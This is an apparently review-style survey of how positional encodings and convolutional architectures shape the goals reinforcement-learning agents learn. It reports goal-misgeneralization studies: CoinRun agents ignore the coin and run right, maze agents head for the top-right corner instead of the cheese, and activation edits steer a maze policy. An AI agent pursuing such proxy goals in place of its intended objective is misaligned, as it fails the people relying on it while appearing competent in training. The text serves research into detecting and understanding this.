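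The usual method is invariant to shifts but not to rotations. In *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer*, Chu, He and colleagues (2026) calculated how much the similarity between two patches at a fixed distance varies with direction. At a distance of eight patches, the variation was about 5% of the mean for the usual method and about 0.5% for their design, which uses three axes 120° apart and rotates them by a different angle in each head.

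### How absolute position leaks back in

A relative encoding makes the scores shift-invariant, but the rest of the network can still reveal where things are.

One source of information about absolute position is the causal mask, which language models use so that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If all scores are equal, the first token has value 1 and the rest have value 0, then token i's output is 1/i, which gives its position. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (Han, Chai and Wang, 2026) describes another route, in which a relative score that keeps growing with distance always selects the first token because it is the farthest one the mask allows.

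The edge of the grid causes a leak even without a mask. Suppose the relative scores are equal for a cell and its two neighbours, and so low elsewhere that the other weights are practically zero. If the agent's token has the value 1 and all others 0, the agent's output is 1/3 in the middle of the corridor and 1/2 in cells 1 and 10, where one neighbour is missing. Further layers can carry this difference inward, much as convolutional layers do with zero padding. Unlike the leak from zero padding, this one disappears on a blank screen if the encoding affects only the scores, because an average of identical values is the same everywhere.

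The readout can also make the output depend on absolute position. Flattening the output tokens gives each position its own weights. Many image transformers read their answer from an extra token that corresponds to no patch. If a rotary network leaves this token unrotated, the token is effectively at position 0, so its attention score with a coin in cell n depends on n. Averaging the output tokens, or reading only the agent's token, avoids both problems.

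Designers sometimes supply absolute position on purpose. *Scalable Multi Agent Diffusion Policies for Coverage Control* (Vatnsdal, Garcia Camargo et al., 2025) uses rotary attention in a robot policy because it preserves shift equivariance. But it also appends each robot's two coordinates to the 32 numbers that summarize its observations, and the network can use these coordinates regardless of what its attention scores depend on.

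For a corridor in which only the agent and the coin are visible, and a policy that reads the agent's token without a mask, the encodings permit the following goals:

| Encoding | Go to the last cell | Go right | Go to the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | excluded | possible | excluded |
| Distance only (ALiBi) | excluded | possible | excluded |
| Signed offset (Shaw and colleagues, rotary) | only through a leak | possible | possible |
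| Absolute | easy | possible | possible, but may not carry over to new positions |

The architecture in the third row does not guarantee that the agent will respond to coins on its left, just as shift invariance did not in the original corridor example. If training produces only heads that favour the right, like the one in the numerical example, a coin on the left gets a small attention weight and barely affects the action.

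The table assumes a fixed view. In an agent-centred view, an absolute encoding carries the information that a relative encoding carries in a fixed view, so it no longer makes place goals easy.

### Attending to a place or to an offset

Han and colleagues tested how cleanly positional encodings separate fixed positions from relative offsets. They trained small transformers to output the token at a target position in a sequence. For some networks the target was a fixed position, either 2 or 5, counting from 0. For others it was a fixed offset, such as one token back. The sequences repeated only twelve different tokens, so that the networks could not identify the target by its content. Training sequences had 10 to 20 tokens and test sequences had 30 to 80, and they scored only positions beyond the training range. The simplest networks, each trained five times, had one layer with one head and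 a causal mask.

| Encoding | Position 2, training | Position 2, length 60 | Position 5, length 60 | Fixed offset, length 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 (one back) |
| Sinusoidal | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.22 (three back) |
| Rotary | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.87 (one back), 1.00 (five back) |
| ALiBi | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 (one back) |
| None | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.16 | below 0.5 |

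Random guessing scores 0.08. Models with absolute encodings learned both target positions and still found them on longer sequences, while models with relative encodings did not learn them even in training. The token at position 2 is ten tokens back from position 12 but eleven back from position 13. A relative attention head whose score peaks at one offset uses that offset from every position, so it cannot track a target at a fixed position.

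The result reverses for offsets. The rotary network transferred "one back" and "five back" to longer sequences, while the learned absolute network fell to chance. Its table ended at the twentieth position, and all later positions shared the last vector, so their scores were tied. ALiBi also failed at offsets, but because its positional score is always highest at distance zero, so a single head cannot give the most weight to the token one back.

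The sinusoidal result shows that a network may fail to learn something it can represent. Han and colleagues prove that sinusoidal vectors can support any fixed offset at any length. But when they fitted only the positional scores to sequences of length 20, the fitted scores pointed one token back at 45% of the new positions at length 60 and 34% at length 128. In Wilson's terms, the encoding did not restrict the network to places, but what the network learned still failed to carry over to longer sequences.

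The division is also less clear in larger networks. With two layers of four heads each, the ALiBi network and the network without an encoding both found the first token perfectly at length 60, although a single head could not. The ALiBi network also reached 1.00 on "one back". Han and colleagues attribute these results to information in the tokens' content, which their theory of single heads leaves out.

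Another test in the same paper more closely resembles an object goal. The target was the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, so its position depended on content. The two-layer network with learned absolute vectors was 99% accurate in training and 27% accurate at length 60. Accuracy fell from 96% to 84% with ALiBi, and from 100% to 43% with rotary encoding. The networks thus performed similarly in training but very differently at length 60. These experiments give only indirect evidence about goals, however, because they measure which token a network finds and reports, and none of the networks acts in an environment.

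### A pursuit game on two map sizes

Fu (2026), in *Do Geometry-Aware Positional Encodings Help Transformers in Spatial Imperfect-Information Games?*, compared positional encodings in a naval game on a hexagonal map, in which British ships hunt German ships they cannot see. One encoding combined learned absolute vectors for rows and columns with a learned relative term for the offset between two cells.

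In the first experiment, each network estimated the probability that a hidden ship was in each cell of a map, given the last sighting and the results of later searches. The rules of this simplified task determine the exact probabilities, so Fu could measure each network's error. The networks trained on 10,000 episodes on a map with 37 cells, and Fu tested them on that map and on one with 61 cells. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct probabilities, which is 0 for a perfect estimate.

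| Encoding | 37-cell map | 61-cell map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.245 | 0.471 |
| Mixed absolute and relative | 0.005 | 8.949 |
| Rotary, two axes | 0.003 | 0.038 |
| Rotary, hexagonal axes | 0.003 | 0.141 |

The mixed encoding did almost as well as the rotary ones on the training map, but far worse than no encoding on the larger map. Fu explains that training never updated the vectors for the outer rows and columns, which left them as arbitrary as a flattening layer's unused weights. The relative part of the encoding did not prevent the failure.

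The encodings ranked differently when the map was rotated or mirrored. Estimates on transformed copies of the same episode agreed most under the two-axis rotary encoding, somewhat less under the mixed encoding, and least under the hexagonal rotary encoding. Fu therefore warns against assuming that coordinates matching the grid make a network equivariant to the grid's rotations and reflections.

Fu also trained policies to imitate the moves of older game programs. With 1,000 training games, hexagonal rotary encoding raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 37.9% without an encoding to 42.5%. With 10,000 games, the gain shrank to about 1.5 points, from 46.4% to 47.9%. The policies then played 7,200 games against three opponents, and the rotary policy's win rate was 1.56 percentage points lower than that of the policy without an encoding (95% confidence interval −4.50 to 1.17). The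 difference varied by pairing. The rotary policy won 72.7% of games rather than 67.0% as the German side against one opponent, but 33.7% rather than 45.7% as the British side against another.

A better representation of space therefore did not reliably produce better play. The first two experiments measure prediction and imitation. The win rates measure behaviour, but a policy can win or lose while pursuing any of several goals. Fu did not train policies with a target in one place and then test them with the target moved.

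### Aligned and unaligned pictures

An absolute encoding should help most when the same things always appear in the same places. Chu and colleagues compared encodings on five image datasets, using the same transformer design within each dataset. The table shows the percentage of images that the networks identified correctly.

| Pictures | Learned absolute | Rotary, two axes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 57.0 | 64.8 |
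| Fingerprints | 88.5 | 96.2 |
| Retinal scans | 71.2 | 74.0 |
| Palms | 85.5 | 78.0 |
| Satellite images | 94.7 | 91.4 |

The palm pictures are aligned using the gaps between the fingers, so a given position falls on the same part of the palm in every picture. The absolute encoding scored 7.5 points higher on these pictures. It scored lower on the first three collections, where objects and patterns appear at different positions and angles. Chu and colleagues group the satellite images with the palm pictures because the satellite images were all taken from overhead at the same scale. This seems less convincing, since a fixed scale does not put a river or a road in the same part of every picture. Most of the figures also come from one training run each.

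These experiments measure only classification, but they suggest why a network might readily learn a place goal. Levels that always have the coin in the same spot on the screen are aligned pictures in this sense. An encoding that uses this alignment helps the network do well on such levels, but performance can drop further when the coin moves.

Costa, Freire and Oliveira (2025), in *The role of positional encodings in the ARC BENCHMARK*, found that the best encoding also depends on the amount of data. They trained transformers separately on ten tasks from ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver must infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. With 10,000 examples per task, a two-dimensional absolute encoding gave the best results, but with 100,000, rotary encoding was slightly ahead. The version of rotary encoding they cite was designed for text, which is one-dimensional, so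 the comparison may reflect the number of dimensions as much as the difference between absolute and relative encodings.

Another experiment by Costa and colleagues shows how much the dimensions matter. CodeT5+, a language model for program code, reads a grid row by row as one long sequence and uses a relative encoding that favours nearby tokens. They trained one copy to connect matching pixels at the two ends of a row, and another on the same puzzles turned by 90°. The model did considerably better on rows. In a grid 15 cells wide, horizontal neighbours are one token apart and vertical neighbours are 15 apart. Changing the encoding to favour the relevant vertical pairs significantly improved the results on columns. Offsets are also ambiguous, because the last cell of a row and the first cell of the next are one token apart but on opposite sides of the grid. Shift invariance along the sequence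 is therefore not the same as shift invariance in the grid. This experiment, too, measured the accuracy of predicted grids and did not involve an agent.

### Robots that travel to goals

Owerko and colleagues compared positional encodings in policies that control movement. In their main task, 100 simulated robots had to spread out over 100 goal positions in a square one kilometre wide. Each robot observed its own velocity and the relative positions of the three nearest robots and the three nearest goals. It exchanged messages with other robots, and a transformer combined the messages using an encoding of the robots' positions. The policies learned by imitating a planner that knew all the positions.

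Owerko and colleagues compared rotary encoding, sinusoidal absolute encoding and a learned absolute encoding, in which a small network turns coordinates into a vector. They measured success as the share of goals with a robot within five metres. In the policies trained for decentralized use, rotary encoding had the highest success rates overall with 100 robots and usually kept its lead in larger teams of up to 1,000. Without a limit on how far robots could attend, its performance fell more sharply as the team grew, and an attention radius of 250 metres gave the best compromise. Each policy was trained only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

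This success rate comes closer to measuring goals than accuracy on pictures or sequences does, because it records where the robots end up. It still can't distinguish the goal of reaching a place from the goal of reaching an object, because the goal positions changed between simulations during training, and a policy that headed for fixed coordinates would already have failed there. An experiment to test whether the encoding affects the learned goal would have to keep the target in one place throughout training, use the same fixed view for every encoding, and move the target afterwards.

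## Moving the target after training: CoinRun and the maze

Langosco and colleagues were the first to move the target in this way after training, without letting the agents learn from the changed levels.

All the agents used the Impala-CNN without its recurrent part, and the network received only the current picture, so an agent could not count its steps or remember where it had been. Each agent trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. That is at least ten times as many levels as Cobbe and colleagues' agents needed to stop overfitting, so memorized layouts are unlikely to explain the results below.

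### CoinRun

In the training levels, the coin lay at the right-hand end next to a wall. Reaching it earned the only reward, worth 10, and ended the episode. In the test levels, the coin lay at a random reachable spot. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues describe the same outcome in their own modified CoinRun, though they call their videos "cherry-picked".

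The agents had kept their skills. In their slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a capability failure with a different change to CoinRun. They alter the picture's contrast, so the agent can no longer make sense of what it sees.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, because many coins lie in its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even their agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed the visible coin somewhat less often, so it may have slightly influenced their movements.

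The agents' view limits which goals they could have learned. Procgen has a setting that centres the picture on the agent, and it is on by default according to the documentation of EnvPool, a library for running game environments in parallel. The level in CoinRun therefore scrolls past the player, so an agent could learn to go to a particular place only if something visible marks it. The number of platform sections also varies between levels, so the coin is not at a fixed distance from the start. The agents could still have learned to keep going right or to go to the end wall, and both goals lead past a coin in the middle of the level.

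### What raises the critic's estimate

To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. Having a coin in view made no significant difference at any stage.

They also computed attribution maps, which show how strongly the critic's estimate reacts to a small change in each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Enemies and saws occasionally stood out too, and the sign of the effect was often hard to interpret. Langosco and colleagues conclude from the maps only that the wall seems to matter more than the coin, and that the coin may still matter somewhat. The image comparison is better evidence because it varies the coin and the stage of the level separately.

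"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" calls the critic's target a location proxy. But the view is centred on the agent, so the critic can recognize the end of a level only by what is on the screen, and the most obvious candidate is the wall. In the terms used for the corridor, the critic has learned to value the wrong object rather than a location.

### Through the end wall

The actor might have learned to go to the wall as well. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent steering toward the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. Instead, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. If these trials were independent, the true rate is very likely above 97%.

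In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. The agent moved on anyway, because the critic influences the actor only during training.

This is good evidence for a direction goal, but training never gave the agent a reason to turn back, because each successful episode ended at the coin, on the near side of the wall. The agent could have learned "go to the wall if it is on the right" without learning any response to a wall on its left. Learned goals are judged by behaviour here, so the result is still "keep going right".

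*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online essay about these experiments, points to two other changes that could distinguish "always travel to the right" from "reach the end of the level". The level could start the agent away from the left edge, or it could end somewhere other than the right edge, as a mirrored level would. In a mirrored level, an agent that had learned to travel right would stay near the start, while one that had learned to look for the end would go left, provided its network recognized the mirrored scenery.

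### Why the actor and the critic differ

The actor and the critic learned different targets although they were trained together, received the same images and shared convolutional layers. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to different inductive biases. The difference plausibly comes from what each has to output.

The critic estimates the expected return. If the agent is 100 steps from the coin and certain to reach it, a discount factor of 0.999 gives an expected return of 10 × 0.999^100, or about 9.0. A one-in-four chance of dying on the way reduces this to about 6.8. A good estimate therefore depends mainly on how much dangerous ground lies ahead, and a nearby wall on the right means almost none is left. The coin provides the same information in training, but it is much smaller than the wall and the critic doesn't need it.

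Getting past the next obstacle and continuing right is the correct policy throughout a level, so the actor doesn't need information about how much of the level remains. The critic's estimates help to train the actor, and because they rise toward the wall, they favour moves to the right. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's target as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Moving right was a proxy for getting closer to the wall, and the wall was a proxy for the coin.

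A better critic may therefore not be enough. Even if the critic had learned the coin's true value, the actor could have learned to run right, because reaching the coin in training always meant running right.

### The maze with cheese in the corner

For their second experiment, Langosco and colleagues changed Procgen's Maze, which normally puts the cheese at a random spot, so that the cheese was always in the top-right corner in training levels but could be anywhere in test levels. The trained agent ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, agents still used the location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

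The maze game has a fixed view. The standard version shows the whole maze, so an agent could learn the goal of reaching a particular place. Cobbe and colleagues restrict the picture to a small patch around the agent only in a variant that tests memory.

The corner's location on the screen varies, however, because the mazes differ in size. As Mini, Grietzer and colleagues explain in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), the game draws every maze on a 25-by-25 grid and pads the unused part. The network receives this grid as a 64-by-64-pixel image, with about 2.6 pixels per cell. If the padding is equal on all sides, the top-right cell of the smallest maze, 3 by 3 cells, is eleven cells to the left of and eleven below that of the largest. This is 28 pixels in each direction, or three to four cells of the network's final feature maps.

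An agent that headed for one fixed pixel would thus have failed in many training mazes. At least two other descriptions fit the training levels:

- The agent goes to the point where the maze's top and right outer walls meet. This corner is a landmark, so the goal is an object goal for the wrong object, like the end wall in the corridor.
- The agent gets as close as it can to the top-right corner of the screen. This is a place goal, and it works in mazes of every size because the nearest cell it can reach is the maze's own corner.

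Moving the cheese does not show whether the agent seeks the top-right corner of the screen or the junction of walls at the maze's top-right corner, because the maze's outline stays in place. Shifting the whole maze within the picture might not show this either, because its top-right cell would usually still be the one nearest the corner of the screen. A better test would open a passage through the outer wall and continue the maze above or to the right of the old corner. An agent seeking the screen's corner would go on through the passage, while one seeking the old junction of walls would find it gone.

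A simple preference for moving up and right is less likely to explain the maze agent's behavior than a preference for moving right is to explain the CoinRun agent's. The player starts in the bottom-left corner, so the target lies up and to the right. But the mazes have no loops, as Mini and colleagues note, so only one direct route connects any two squares. That route often leads left or down for a while, and an agent that always took the upward or rightward opening would get stuck in dead ends. The maze agent must choose between branches by where they lead, which requires some information about the destination.

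### Keys in the inventory

A third experiment by Langosco and colleagues had no fixed target. The agent collected keys in a maze and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned rewards. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

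The agent also occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys, which the game displays in the top-right corner of the screen, outside the maze. A convolutional filter that detects keys responds to a key anywhere on the screen, which may explain why the agent treated the display as more keys to collect. If so, equivariance led the agent to apply its object goal to pictures it could not collect.

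### One architecture in every experiment

These experiments show which goals the agents learned, but not that the architecture was the cause, because Langosco and colleagues used only one kind of network. They expect the outcome to depend mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, but they also used only one algorithm, so they could not measure how much either contributed.

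Comparing CoinRun with the maze does not isolate the effect of the view, because the games also differ in their controls, obstacles and routes to the target. The CoinRun agent, which had an agent-centred view, learned a direction, and the maze agent, which had a fixed view, learned a corner, as the analysis of views would suggest. But moving right is nearly always correct in CoinRun, so an agent with a fixed view might have learned to do so too.

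When a maze's target moved around in training, the same kind of network learned to seek it, and at test time it usually followed the target's colour rather than its shape. The architecture therefore allows object goals. If it contributed to the results in CoinRun and the corner maze, it did so by creating a preference that the training levels did not correct.

### Agents and devices

Calling any of these outcomes a goal requires a way to tell a goal from a mechanical reaction. Langosco and colleagues used the one that Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed in *Agents and Devices* (2018). It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and by its beliefs and desires. A falling stone is easier to explain by Newton's laws than by a wish to reach the ground. For a program that plays Go well, the easier explanation is that it wants to win, because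 the mechanical one involves millions of weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple.

Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation. They observed a triangle moving through a small grid with four coloured balloons. In the device explanation, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the cell ahead. In the agent explanation, the triangle tries to reach one of the balloons and takes a best move except for occasional errors. The device explanation averages over all such rules, and the agent explanation averages over the four balloons and a range of error rates. Bayes' rule, with even prior odds, then gives the probability that the triangle is an agent. The table shows the negative log probability of the path under each explanation, so a lower number means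 a better fit.

| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | device (probability 0.92) |

The fourth path shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient. The balloon was hard to reach, so arriving there was good evidence of a goal despite the detours. A short list of reactions explains the turning at walls better than a wish to avoid them does.

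In Langosco and colleagues' own grid, the candidate goals were all the accessible squares, plus the true goal wherever it happened to be. Their scripted paths were of four kinds:

- "As in training" takes the shortest route from a random start to the goal, which is in its usual place.
- "Wrong goal" takes the shortest route to the usual place although the goal has moved. It imitates the maze agent.
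- "Lost skill" moves at random for 50 steps, unless it crosses the one route that the policy has memorized, which it then follows.
- "Robust" takes the shortest route to the goal, wherever it is.

| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong goal | 14.1 | 30.0 | 0.9999 |
| Lost skill | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

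For the "wrong goal" path, the difference of 15.9 means that the path is about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The path earns no reward, but the test classifies it as goal-directed because the old position is one of the candidate goals. This validates the definition on paths whose correct classification was known in advance. Langosco and colleagues did not run the calculation on their trained CoinRun and maze agents.

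### Is moving right a goal or a habit?

"Goal" may seem too strong a word for an agent that moves right, because holding down one button is a habit that need not involve the coin, the wall or the end of the level.

In CoinRun, a policy can often reach the coin by habit alone. To find out what score is trivially achievable, Cobbe and colleagues trained policies with the picture masked out. In CoinRun these policies averaged 5 out of 10, which corresponds to reaching the coin in about half of the levels. They saw and remembered nothing, so they could only draw each action from the same fixed probabilities, which is habit in the strictest sense. Reaching the coin reliably requires reacting to saws, enemies and chasms, and Langosco and colleagues' agents still reacted to them when the coin moved.

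The agents-and-devices test can, in principle, distinguish a habit from a goal. If a short table of reactions predicts the agent's moves as well as "it is trying to get further right" does, the agent is better described as having a habit. A goal is the better description if the moves vary with the terrain but keep leading to the same outcome. The evidence for a goal is stronger for the maze agent than for the CoinRun agent, since the maze agent reaches the corner by different routes in different mazes and sometimes has to move away from it first.

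The answer also depends on which explanations the observer considers. Suppose the triangle walks straight along a corridor of twenty cells, making nineteen moves to the right through empty cells. By Orseau and colleagues' formulas, the device explanation gives this walk a probability of

6 / (20 × 21 × 22) ≈ 0.00065

If the agent's goal is the last cell, the walk has a probability of 1/20, averaged over error rates. If all twenty cells are equally likely goals, the walk has a probability of about 1/20 × 1/20 = 0.0025 under the agent explanation, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 0.8. If the corridor is one row of a 20-by-20 grid with 400 possible goals, the same walk has a probability of about 0.000125 under the agent explanation, and the probability that the triangle is an agent falls to about 0.16.

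The goals in Langosco and colleagues' grid were all places to reach, so for CoinRun the list of candidate goals would also have to include "keep going right". The device explanation would need rules that react to pixels. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors over goals are hard to define, and that the division into agents and devices is somewhat restrictive.

Later work has tried to make such measurements practical. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds, and attempts experiments in more complex environments. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) examines how far a system can be seen as optimizing a goal. It bases its model of goal-directed behaviour on the principle of maximum entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond what is known. Its algorithms can use goals represented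 by neural networks, so they may scale to agents like those in CoinRun.

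## Inside a maze-solving network

Moving the cheese shows where an agent goes, but not what in its network makes it go there. Mini and colleagues searched one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents for activations that track the cheese, then changed them to see whether the agent would go somewhere else.

In the agent's training levels, the cheese was on a random free square in the top-right 5-by-5 region of the maze. A policy that only went to the corner would have missed the cheese in many of those levels. Training therefore rewarded both getting to the region and finding the cheese inside it. The network is a wide version of the Impala-CNN with 3.5 million parameters.

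### Cheese or corner

The test mazes have no loops, so the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at a single square, unless one target lies on the way to the other. Mini and colleagues call this the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the trained region, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting the cheese would be right that often.

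A logistic regression with three distances did better, at 82.4%. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was far from the top-right corner in a straight line, or far from the decision square, whether in steps or in a straight line.

| Distances in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner | 75.9% |
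| Without steps to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight line to the cheese | 81.7% |

The cheese's distance from the corner matters most. In one example from Mini and colleagues, the agent detours four squares to reach the cheese. In another, it does not detour even two squares, and they suggest this is because the cheese is farther from the corner. Neither a pure object goal nor a pure place goal explains this behavior, and they conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. Occasionally the agent reaches neither target and settles in a dead end.

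The agent also seems to respond to the straight-line distance to the cheese in the picture. This is odd because an agent that maximizes discounted reward should care about the number of steps, and a wall can make a nearby piece of cheese a long walk away. The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the effect of the cheese's distance from the corner. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on thirteen networks, trained with cheese regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15. A greater straight-line distance made the agent less likely to go to the cheese in nine networks, had no effect in three, and made it more likely to in one. A greater distance between the cheese and the corner made the agent less likely to go to the cheese in all thirteen.

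### Eleven maps of the cheese

About halfway through, the network has 128 feature maps of 16 by 16 cells, or 32,768 activations. The maps are slightly coarser than the maze, with 16 cells along each side for the maze's 25 squares. Mini and colleagues looked through the maps and found eleven with high values where the cheese is. In map 55, for example, the high values move left when the cheese moves left, as the equivariance of convolution would suggest.

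A map can track the cheese without affecting what the agent does. To test whether the eleven maps affect its behavior, Mini and colleagues replaced them with those the network had computed for a different maze, and left everything else unchanged. If the maps matter only because they carry the cheese's position, maps from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while maps from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should change the agent's choices. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese's position differed and in 11% when it was the same.

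The 11% means that the maps also encode something besides the cheese's position. A second measurement, averaged over all free squares in 30 mazes, gave a weaker contrast. The action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the second maze's cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For eleven other randomly chosen maps, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The average includes many squares where the cheese's position doesn't affect the right move, so it may hide larger changes at a few important squares.

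### Changing one activation

Mini and colleagues then set a single activation in map 55 to a high value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to the edited activation.

To measure this, they removed the cheese, chose a target square, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions along the direct path to it. On 13-by-13 mazes, this mean averaged 0.647 when they edited map 55 and 0.695 when they made a smaller edit to all eleven maps. These are per-step probabilities rather than success rates, so an agent that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

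The edits worked less well the farther the target square was from the route between the start and the top-right corner, partly because the unedited agent seldom goes to those distant squares anyway. At every distance, the edits made the agent more likely to reach the target.

The training levels suggest a further reason. The smaller mazes were padded equally on all sides, so during training the cheese appeared only in a diagonal band from the centre of the picture to its top-right corner. The first half of the network can mark cheese outside this band because it applies the same filters across the whole picture, but the later layers never had to learn how to use those marks.

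A reader of Mini and colleagues' original post asked why they considered map 55 part of the agent's motivation, when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. They replied that by motivation they mean whatever part of the computation draws the agent toward a region that moves with the cheese. The edit can't show which reading is right, because an agent would go to the same square whether it had a false belief about the cheese or a new target.

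### The cheese vector

A second kind of intervention changes all 32,768 activations at once. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with the agent at the start, once with the cheese and once without it, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They call the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it at every later step made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese in a sample of 100 mazes, but adding it had no effect.

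Subtracting one maze's vector in another maze worked only if the cheese was within about two squares of its old position. That distance is about five pixels, or slightly more than one cell of the 16-by-16 maps. If the vector represented how much the agent values cheese, subtracting it should work wherever the cheese is. Subtracting the vector evidently removes a mark from one part of the picture instead. In many mazes the agent then behaved just as it did when the cheese was hidden, but in a few it did not, so this explanation is incomplete.

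The network thus records the cheese's location in screen coordinates. This record moves with the cheese, and any agent that seeks an object in a fixed view needs one like it, so it does not make the network's goal a place goal. Place starts to matter in the next step, where how strongly the recorded location attracts the agent depends on how close that location is to the top-right corner.

### The top-right vector

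Turner, one of Mini's co-authors, made a similar vector for the corner. Peli Grietzer, another co-author, had observed that the agent is drawn more strongly to the top right when the maze extends closer to the corner of the screen. Turner therefore took a maze, opened a corridor to a higher top-right square, and subtracted the original maze's activations from those of the changed maze. Adding the difference to the activations in the original maze often drew the agent to the top-right corner, including in mazes where it had previously stopped short. Subtracting it did not make the agent avoid the corner, and Turner could not explain why.

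Moving the cheese left open whether the agent seeks the corner of the screen or the junction of the maze's outer walls. These results suggest it seeks the corner of the screen, because a corridor near that corner pulls it more strongly. But the corridor also creates a new junction of walls farther up, so the agent might be seeking that instead.

Transfers between mazes of different sizes are more informative. When Turner added a vector from a very small maze to the activations for a larger one, the agent went to the middle of the larger maze. The corner of a small maze lies near the middle of the screen, so we would expect this if the vector marks a position on the screen. A vector for "go up and right" or "find the corner of the walls" should have led the agent to the top right. But this is one striking example among several, and in another the effect looked more like "go up and then right".

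Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector made the agent ignore the cheese and head for the corner, so the two influences are at least partly separate inside the network.

### From a location to a direction

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) follows the same agent's computation to the last convolutional layer, just before flattening. It compares two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the route to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. The activations differ most in channel 121, where their sum is high when the agent should go up. In channel 73, the sum is high when the agent should go right.

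The next table covers 25-by-25 mazes with the agent at the decision square and a high total in channel 121. Each row is based on 1,000 mazes.

| Cheese | Agent goes up, toward the cheese | Agent goes up, toward the corner | Agent goes another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the trained region | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Elsewhere | 34.7% | 60.4% | 4.9% |

The agent goes up in at least about 95% of cases in both rows, so the final layers respond to the channel in the same way, but different things make the channel active. A high total almost always means the cheese is up when the cheese is in the trained region, but more often means the corner is up when the cheese is elsewhere. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because decision squares tend to be closer to both targets when the cheese is in the trained region.

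Setting the channel to zero changed the agent's behaviour. In 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, so going up was seldom useful, the agent found the cheese 52% of the time with the channel at zero and 40% of the time otherwise.

Channel 121 already favours the corner before the flattening step, so flattening cannot fully explain why the agent learned to seek a place. The convolutional layers could have located the corner from the zero padding at the edge of the picture or from the maze's outer walls. Flattening may still have contributed indirectly, because training adjusts all the layers together.

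The channel's high values occur only around the agent, and their total is enough to predict the direction. Global average pooling would preserve that total. By this stage, the network has turned two locations on the screen into a direction of movement, which a pooled network could use just as well.

The follow-up also offers a "wild guess" that doesn't involve layers. The agent may have learned early in training to go to the corner and later to look for the cheese, and training may have ended before the first habit disappeared.

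### Several targets in one network

In the Procgen game Heist, an agent must collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, before it takes a gem. In an agent with a five-layer convolutional network, the same channels respond to every key and to the gem, at different strengths, and no separate maps for the different keys emerged.

In a cross-shaped maze without locks, this agent takes the blue key first 93% of the time, although it could go straight to the gem. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one late convolutional layer makes it take the green key first 94% of the time, probably because these activations normally rise as the agent collects keys, so the higher values resemble those from later in the game.

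Locations in the activations again match locations in the picture. Setting the activations for one arm of the cross to zero keeps the agent out of that arm, whichever key lies there. Convolution therefore does not always produce dedicated maps like those for the cheese. Whether they form may depend on the number of targets in training or the size of the network.

### Plans on a Sokoban board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them. The boxes and targets are in different places in each level, so an agent cannot succeed by learning a fixed location. Researchers have examined the internals of a convolutional Sokoban agent that has a memory and processes the board several times before each move.

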